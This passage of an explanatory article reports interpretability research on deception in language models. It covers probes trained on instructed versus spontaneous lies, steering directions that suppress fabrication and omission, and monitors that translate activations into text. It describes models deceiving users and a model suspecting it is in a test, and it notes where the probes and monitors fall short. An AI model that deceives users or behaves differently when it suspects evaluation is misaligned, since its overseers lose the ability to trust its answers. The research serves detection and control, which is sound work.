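| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, while transfer in the other direction was weaker and more fragile. Luikham's best score for that direction, 0.89, came from training the probe at the last token of the prompt and applying it to the tokens of the answer, at layer 35. The same arrangement scored 0.50 at layers 20 and 25. A developer with only instructed examples would have no obvious way to find the layer that works.

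The probes transferred much worse when they also had to identify the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed answers recognised 99.5% of the honest answers in the spontaneous scenarios, but only 39% of the omissions and 16% of the fabrications. Fabrications are usually the more typical lies, so the probe does not cover typical instances and miss the rest. It may have classified some of the missed fabrications as omissions rather than honest answers.

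Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also works on the more obvious instructed kind. The labels may also matter, because in the instructed scenarios they depended on whether the prompt contained an instruction to deceive, and a probe could score perfectly by detecting that instruction. The spontaneous prompts contained no such instruction, so a probe trained on them had to detect something else.

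That makes the success of the spontaneous probe fairly good evidence that the two kinds of deception share more than an instruction. But they may not share an intention, because in both sets honest answers report the fact in the prompt and deceptive answers contradict it or leave it out. A probe that detected only this mismatch would also transfer well. Testing the probe on honest mistakes could separate the two explanations, since a model that misreads the incident report gives a false answer without intending to deceive.

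The geometry also points to a partial overlap. Luikham calculated a direction for each kind of deception by subtracting the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Squaring these figures gives the shared part of each direction's squared length, 27% for fabrication and 19% for omission, so most of each direction is specific to its setting.

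#### Controlling deception

Luikham then added the directions to the model's activations, or subtracted them, while it answered. The judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for deception. These are the averages when Luikham subtracted directions taken from the last token of the prompt:

| Scenarios | Kind of deception | No steering | Minus the instructed direction | Minus the spontaneous direction |
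|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 50 | 17 | 14 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 93 | 7 | 38 |
| Instructed | Omission | 80 | 14 | 40 |

The instructed directions generally worked better than the spontaneous ones, the reverse of the result for probes. Adding the instructed direction for fabrication raised the score in spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. None of six random directions raised it above 8.

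Since the model rarely fabricated without being told to, Luikham also separately analyzed the scenarios in which it did. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction. The exact percentages match 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. Random directions made 35% of the answers honest, which shows why a steering experiment needs them for comparison.

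Directions taken from the last token of the prompt were the most effective for steering deception, even though a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. Probes worked well on the answers, but directions taken from there were often worse for steering. For example, subtracting the direction for spontaneous omission taken from the answers slightly raised the score in spontaneous scenarios, to 55.

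Both results can be true, because the difference between two averages may be useful for steering even when individual cases overlap too much for a probe to classify. Luikham cites a similar finding by Galeone and colleagues (2026), in which the direction that showed whether a model knew about a subject was at right angles to the one that made it decline to answer. So a developer who can stop a model from lying by subtracting a direction can't assume the same direction will reveal when it lies.

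These results all come from one model, with scenarios written by another. Luikham checked 120 of the judge's ratings by hand and agreed with 85% of the fabrication ratings and 82% of the omission ratings. In some disagreements, the judge counted a missing detail as an omission although the user had received everything needed for an accurate answer.

### Why the test cases are typical

To test whether a probe detects intent, researchers need examples in which the intent is known. When a model gives a false answer in ordinary use, it may be deceiving the user, making a mistake or repeating an error from its training data. Researchers therefore stage situations that leave little doubt about intent. The prompt states the truth and supplies a motive to deceive, the user asks a direct question, and the answer is plainly false or incomplete. These cases are central examples of lying because they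 have nearly all the features people look for in a lie.

Selecting which answers to include can make the examples even more typical. Luikham dropped answers that mixed fabrication and omission equally from the data used to train and test the probes. Luikham also planned to include distortion, in which a model misleads someone with technically true statements, but had difficulty producing spontaneous examples. The test therefore lacks the cases that people find hardest to classify as lies, and high accuracy on the rest is little evidence of how well the probes would classify them.

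Staging also makes it unclear whose intent the probe detects. If a prompt warns of heavy fines should the model report an injury, the model has a reason to think the factory wants the injury hidden. A model that conceals it may be following what it takes to be the factory's wishes, even though the answer counts as spontaneous in Luikham's terms.

A model may also recognise that the situation is staged. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of alignment evaluations, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a probe validated on those tests might work differently in ordinary use.

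### Translating activations into text

Written descriptions of a model's activations may reveal a suspicion of being tested even when the model's output doesn't mention it. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The suspicion appeared more often in descriptions from evaluations than in those from real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

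The descriptions can also be wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually still fitted the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But for intent, the details can matter more than the theme. A description could be right that an activation concerns deception but wrong about whether the deceiver is the user, a character or the model.

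A plausible description may not even depend on the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found in *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) that popular methods for describing activations in words could succeed on earlier benchmarks without any access to the internals of the model they were supposed to describe. If a prompt contains a motive to lie, another model can guess from the prompt alone that deception is likely. The rhyme experiment avoids this problem better than a benchmark does, because it tests whether editing a description changes the model's behaviour.

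Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic is nonetheless investing in such tools. Its interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
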